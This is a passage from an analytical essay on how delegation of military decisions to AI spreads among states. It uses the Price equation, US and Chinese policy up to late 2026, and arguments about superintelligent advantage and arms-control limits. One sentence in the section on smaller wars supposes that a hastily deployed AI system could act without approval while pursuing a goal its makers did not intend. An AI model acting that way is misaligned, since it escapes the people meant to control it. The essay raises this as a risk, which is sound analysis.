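The American population geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that does this for any trait in any population:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here *z* is 1 for a state that delegates and 0 for a laggard, so its average, *z̄*, is the share of states that delegate. The symbol Δ means the change over some period. Each state's *w* is 1 if it survives the period and 0 if it does not, so *w̄* is the share of states that survive. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if delegating states survive more often than laggards, so we can call the term containing it the survival term. The rest is the change term, in which E(*w*Δ*z*) is the sum of the surviving states' changes in practice, divided by the number of original states.

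In the example from the start, five of the ten states delegate. If a rival destroys one laggard, nine-tenths of the states survive, and half of the original ten both survive and delegate. The covariance between survival and delegation is 0.5 – 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.05. Dividing by 0.9 gives 0.056, and the change term is zero, so the share that delegates rises from 50% to about 56%. If one laggard instead starts to delegate, all ten states survive, the covariance is zero and the change term is 1/10, so the share rises to 60%.

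The equation is most useful when elimination and conversion happen together. If a rival destroys one laggard and another laggard converts, the share of states that delegate rises from 50% to about 67%, or six of the nine survivors. The survival term contributes a third of that rise and the change term two-thirds. A rival can also destroy a state that delegates. If no laggard converts, the survival term is then negative and the share falls to 44%.

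The equation is true by definition, so it cannot identify causes. If the destruction of one laggard frightens its neighbour into delegating, the neighbour's conversion counts in the change term, even though a state death prompted it. The change term also includes both wartime learning and anticipation, and telling them apart requires knowing whether each state was fighting when it converted. Russia and Ukraine have both survived their war so far, so their increase in delegation since 2022 belongs entirely to the change term.

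### How fast each mechanism could work

If only laggards die, at an annual rate *s*, and no state changes its practice, the ratio of delegating states to laggards grows by the same proportion every year. For the delegating share to rise from 10% to 90%, that ratio must grow 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1, which takes ln(81)/*s* years, or about 4.4/*s*. That is about 4,400 years if one laggard in a thousand dies each year, and about 440 years if one in a hundred does, which is close to the earlier result for 200 states. Even the lower death rate is higher than the rate for recognised states since 1945.

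In the wartime learning model, no state dies, and laggards at war copy the states that delegate. Each laggard converts at a rate equal to *c* times the share of states that delegate. The ratio again grows by a constant proportion, so the same formula applies with *c* in place of *s*. If *c* is 1 a year, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 years of war. With the same *c*, a laggard would take about ten years of war on average to convert if a tenth of states delegated, and about one year if nearly all did.

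These figures are illustrative. The elimination calculation assumes that only laggards are eliminated and leaves out new states, both of which make elimination look faster than it would be. The copying calculation assumes that every state is at war at once, that any laggard can copy any other state and that no state reverts. Its rate of 1 a year is a guess. That rate is consistent with how fast assault tactics spread on the Western Front, but those armies were rich and in daily contact.

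If rivals destroy one in a hundred laggards a year, copying would be faster than elimination unless the guess about copying's rate were at least a hundred times too high. For elimination to match copying at the guessed rate, rivals would have to destroy about 63% of the remaining laggards every year.

How much of the world is fighting makes a bigger difference. If each state is at war one year in ten, it takes 44 calendar years to accumulate 4.4 years of war. Or suppose that 20 of 200 states are fighting, and that a tenth of the belligerents and a tenth of the other states delegate at first. If the share rises to 90% among the belligerents and stays the same among the others, the worldwide share rises only from 10% to 18%. Wartime learning can therefore transform the armies that are fighting but have little effect on most of the world, unless states at peace watch and copy them.

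### Before, during and after a war

| | Elimination | Wartime learning | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the share rises | After wars, as laggards disappear | In steps, during wars | Before wars, as fear of rivals grows |
| Where it rises | Among the states left on the map | Among states that are fighting | Among states that feel threatened and can pay |
| Which decisions go to machines | Those that win wars | Those the enemy is disrupting | Those that planners expect to matter |
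| What happens at peace | Little, unless the winners change their minds | Use may fall, but the equipment remains | Delegation falls only if the threat does |

Under elimination, the set of existing states should change more than any one state's army does. The increase in delegation would appear after the fighting, when states that delegate make up a larger share of the survivors.

Wartime learning makes the narrower prediction that armies first give up the decisions where the enemy can disrupt human control. In Ukraine, both armies first let software take over in the last seconds of a drone's flight, where jamming was worst. Officers continued to plan long-range raids, a task jammers could not interfere with. The prediction would fail if armies at war handed over the choice of which towns to attack as readily as control of the last few hundred metres of flight.

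If states delegate in anticipation of conflict, they should delegate more when they face greater threats, whether or not anyone is fighting. Milner and Solstad found that railways and telephones spread faster when power was less concentrated, which is evidence that states adopted those technologies in this way.

A further test is whether armies keep delegating in peacetime, which the Russia–Ukraine war cannot show until it ends. An army that delegated during a war would have reasons to reverse afterward, because jamming would stop, there would be time to test machines properly, and the public would be less likely to forgive an accident. But reversal may be harder for AI than for earlier wartime practices, because an army keeps its guidance software after the soldiers who learned to use it have gone home. It could also switch off automatic target selection in a day and then find that it lacked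 the people to select targets. Kempkey and colleagues warn that early decisions to deploy AI can be difficult to correct once an army has built its infrastructure around them.

The long-run share of states that delegate depends heavily on how many new delegators put people back in charge after a war. At the copying rate assumed above, a four-year war involving every state would raise the share from 10% to about 86%. If half of the new delegators then did so, it would fall to 48%.

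Under anticipation, what governments expect next matters more than whether they have signed a peace treaty. A ceasefire that both sides regard as a pause would give neither a reason to stop delegating. Under elimination, the surviving states learned nothing during the war, so they have nothing to unlearn when it ends. A victor with no enemies left might still decide it prefers to have officers in charge.

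### What American forces had delegated by late 2026

If anticipation is strong, states should delegate before they fight a major war, and states with the most worrying rivals should do so first. The United States and China are the obvious cases to check, because each is the other's most powerful rival and the two are not at war.

The United States is an imperfect test, since it has been fighting Iran. FOX 29's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* describes AI speeding up targeting and intelligence analysis in that war. This counts as the lowest degree of delegation if officers really consider each target the software proposes. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a September hearing in Washington doubted that officers can do this. An officer who has to approve targets faster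 than anyone could check them has given up most of the decision.

American forces had begun to delegate well before that war. Horowitz's 2018 article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, describes Project Maven, a programme to automate the analysis of drone video. The middle degree of delegation is even older. DefenseScoop (2023) gives "fire and forget" missiles, which home in by themselves after an operator aims them, as an example of weapons the Pentagon classes as semi-autonomous.

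The highest degree of delegation is much harder to find. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review that American policy requires for autonomous weapons. Either no weapon had both the autonomy and the lethality to need it, or any that did had received a waiver. By 2026 the Pentagon was working on the components, including target recognition and seeing through camouflage, according to a congressional watchdog's survey covered in Eisner (2026), *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Software that recognises a destroyer might still leave a person to decide whether to sink it, so these projects are evidence of preparation rather than delegation.

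The clearest sign of anticipation is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on 30 September 2026 to speed the adoption of drones and robots across all the services. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth justified it partly by "Ukraine's lesson", which he took to be the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", rather than the superiority of any one drone. The United States was copying from another country's war, much as Chile copied from Prussia's, without having lost a war to drones itself.

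Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set the timetable for the command. The services were to receive directions on career fields for robotics by 4 December, the president was to receive a nominee for commander by 7 January, and the command was to reach its first working capability by 1 October 2027. Rosen would look for a four-star commander and a separate career path, though it will take years to see whether officers who specialise in drones get promoted. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

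The team setting up the command is called Project Agincourt, after the English victory of 1415, which Hegseth credited to the longbow. Vincent points out that France went on to win the Hundred Years' War, so the battle illustrates Tattar's argument about short-lived advantages better than it illustrates Hegseth's.

None of this commits the United States to letting machines choose targets. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces in large numbers, which an army can do even if every drone has a human pilot. So far, anticipation has led to new institutions and a lot of advisory AI, but there is little public evidence of weapons that select targets themselves.

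### What the American rules require

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or DoDD 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording dates from the 2012 version and does not require a person to approve each strike. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, criticizes the 2023 revision for leaving the wording ambiguous. Since no one has defined what level is appropriate, the armed forces could delegate much more without changing the text.

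The directive's definitions also leave room for interpretation. It treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development, but semi-autonomous ones generally do not. A drone that hunts trucks along a road its operator has chosen could count as either kind, depending on whether "the trucks on that road" are a specific group. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, apparently including software that only recommends targets.

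On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for clear accountability and systems that people can steer and control. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, describe the policy as placing accountability within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. Under the memorandum, agencies must also end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, which removes one possible source of restraint.

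Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had written to Hegseth about the danger of a hurried revision. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives early September as the deadline for the update. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued a new text.

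Senators have backed both human control over autonomous weapons and wider use of them. A bill from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would make the Pentagon sort autonomous weapons by the level of human judgement they require, and keep a means of switching off any system that behaves in an unintended or illegal way. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of this language into its annual defence bill in June. The defence bill also largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. These senators evidently see no conflict between delegating more and keeping people responsible, and there need not be one at the lower degrees of delegation. At the highest degree, nobody chooses the individual strike, so a commander can be responsible only in the sense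 of answering for it afterwards.

### Why China is harder to judge

China would be a cleaner test because it has not fought a major war since 1979, but its armed forces publish much less about their weapons and rules. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes Zhousidun, a Chinese-made set of images for training software to find the radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Whoever built it was preparing for a war that has not happened, as anticipation predicts. The dataset does not show that the Chinese navy uses such software, or that a missile carrying it could attack without an officer's approval.

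China's diplomatic position leaves a lot of room for delegation. At talks in Geneva in 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. A drone with an off switch would fall outside that definition even if it chose all its own targets.

Evidence from the two countries therefore supports the prediction that rivals prepare in peacetime, but does not yet show that they let AI choose targets then. By late 2026, the best public evidence of AI choosing targets came from Russia and Ukraine. This fits wartime learning better than elimination, although secrecy may partly explain it, since outsiders can learn things from battlefield wreckage that they can't learn from a test range.

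### If one state pulls far ahead

All of these predictions rely on the past, when states rarely died and armies usually had time to respond. AI could change both. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would speed up every kind of military invention, so a state that alone had it could develop several new weapons before its rivals understood the first.

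Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals without disabling their nuclear deterrents, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could overcome the deterrents too, perhaps by locating hidden submarines and mobile launchers or by shooting down any missiles fired in retaliation. They compare the possible gap between such a state and its rivals to the one between the conquistadors and the Aztecs.

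In that case the speed calculations would be badly wrong. Suppose one state in ten delegates and conquers the other nine within a year. The share of states that delegate rises from 10% to 100%, and the survival term of the Price equation accounts for the entire rise. The other nine could not learn fast enough to save themselves, since even Ukraine, which was learning unusually fast, took years to make guided drones common.

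One objection comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* itself. The paper predicts that rivals will sabotage any project that might produce such a lead, by hacking it or, if necessary, attacking its data centres. It calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and argues that this already describes the position of the leading AI powers. If sabotage works, it holds the leader back instead of making the laggards adopt anything, so the world would delegate later. But sabotage requires a rival to see the danger in time and to accept the risk of starting a war. The paper mentions that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and the Soviet Union and China both became nuclear powers.

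The nuclear precedent also raises doubts about whether a leading state would use its advantage to eliminate its rivals. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to destroy the Soviet Union. But it had few bombs at first, and a superintelligent system might offer easier and less bloody ways to win. Still, elimination depends on the leading state both wanting and being able to absorb or control its rivals.

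Others doubt that a large lead would last. Horowitz argued in 2018 that if commercial companies drive AI forward and military uses resemble civilian ones, the technology will spread quickly and being first will be worth less. Being first would be worth more if the important military uses came out of secret defence research, or if only the richest countries could afford the computing power. He also stressed that inventing a technology is different from using it well. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first saw its aircraft mainly as spotters for battleships, and the American and Japanese navies overtook it. However, Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, built for particular tasks, which he expected to matter most for the next two decades. Considering only narrow AI looks less justified in 2026, and his argument does not show that a lead in superintelligence would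 be short.

Gupta and Reddie make a similar objection based on what armies already use. Ukraine's guidance software uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, and runs on chips roughly fourteen times less powerful than the best ones American firms may sell to approved Chinese buyers. A country far behind in building giant models can therefore still make drones that recognise a tank. This is a good reason to expect targeting software to spread widely, but that software does little to protect such a country against weapons that only a superintelligent system could design.

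Another problem is that the decisive-advantage argument concerns a lead in AI, which a state could have without letting machines choose targets. Its AI might design a better missile defence while officers kept every decision to fire. Its rivals would then fall because their research was slower, including any rival that had delegated every targeting decision to weaker machines. So even if the argument is right, it gives states more reason to fear falling behind in AI research than to fear keeping people in charge. Keeping people in charge would carry the same danger only if the new weapons worked too fast for people to direct, which is plausible for missile defence and cyberattacks but less obviously true of a war as a whole.

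### How smaller wars could loosen limits on AI

A great-power war may never happen, but smaller wars are common. The August 2026 paper by Kempkey and colleagues covers all wars except those between great powers. The wars it covers include civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a weaker country. By one count the paper cites, 61 conflicts involving at least one state were active in 2024, the most in data going back to 1946.

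They describe such wars as testing grounds. Ukraine's Avengers software, which scans drone footage, marks about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and no exercise could have produced that much experience. What one army learns then spreads to others. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and Iran passes designs tested in Ukraine to the Houthis and Hezbollah, the armed groups it backs in Yemen and Lebanon. Armed forces elsewhere see drones succeed and buy their own. Wartime learning by a few armies thus leads many others to act in anticipation, which may be how delegation spreads beyond the few states that are fighting.

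Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, but much less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely. The war in Ukraine may show that drones favour the defender by inflicting ruinous losses on massed armoured attacks, and a defensive advantage would be stabilising. They also quote an objection from Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, who argued in 2021 that military spending on AI was far too low to count as an arms race.

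Smaller wars could loosen limits on AI in two main ways. If armies use autonomous weapons without penalty, other governments may stop seeing them as unacceptable, and the great powers may then feel freer to use them against each other. Armies in a hurry may also neglect safety. They might give a poorly controlled system access to sensitive intelligence, or let it act without approval, before anyone notices that it is pursuing a goal its makers did not intend.

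Each step could turn out differently. Norms sometimes survive violations, and a weapon that malfunctions in public might strengthen the case for a ban. Safety might require little sacrifice. Kempkey and colleagues also concede that ordinary competition might create much of the same pressure without any smaller wars. The new American command fits their account of how lessons spread, because Hegseth cited Ukraine when he announced it. It is weaker evidence that limits are loosening. FOX 29 reports that Trump wanted the directive on autonomous weapons updated to account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities, a reason that would apply even without the war in Ukraine.

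### What this means for limits agreed before a war

Suppose several states agree in peacetime that a person must confirm every target. How long the agreement lasts depends on what pushes them to break it.

Under elimination, such a limit is safe as long as every state keeps it, because none gains an advantage. If one state cheats, the rest are in danger, but at past rates of conquest they would usually have decades to notice and respond. If AI can produce a decisive advantage, they might have only months. An agreement would then have to restrict the development of the most capable AI and include inspections from the start, since a rule about who confirms targets would apply too late.

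Under wartime learning, states can observe a limit on delegation for years and then abandon it within months of the first battle. They will probably abandon it first for whatever functions the enemy is disrupting. Under an agreement that banned terminal guidance, an army facing heavy jamming would have to accept that most of its drones will miss. An agreement that allowed guidance but required a person to choose the target would require the army to give up much less, so it has a better chance of surviving a war. It would be harder to maintain where drones hunt beyond the reach of any reliable link.

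Negotiators could also build exceptions into the limit. American policy already lets the deputy defense secretary waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". A statute listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of any waiver, with the reasons for it and how long it should last. An expected end date gives officials an occasion to restore the limit, which matters if armies tend to keep what they adopt in wartime. But the government that wants the waiver also decides what counts as urgent.

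Under anticipation, a limit is most useful before a war, because it can change what rivals expect of each other. But good evidence of restraint is hard to provide. A drone that waits for approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn the first into the second overnight. Governments might find it easier to verify things that change slowly, such as how many people an army trains to choose targets, or whether its drones carry the radio equipment needed to receive approval.

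Armies cannot learn by trial and error whether to let machines decide on a nuclear launch. The pressure to automate that decision comes almost entirely from fear of what a first strike might do, so reassurance in peacetime could relieve much of it. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement did not provide for inspections, so each government still has to trust the other to comply.
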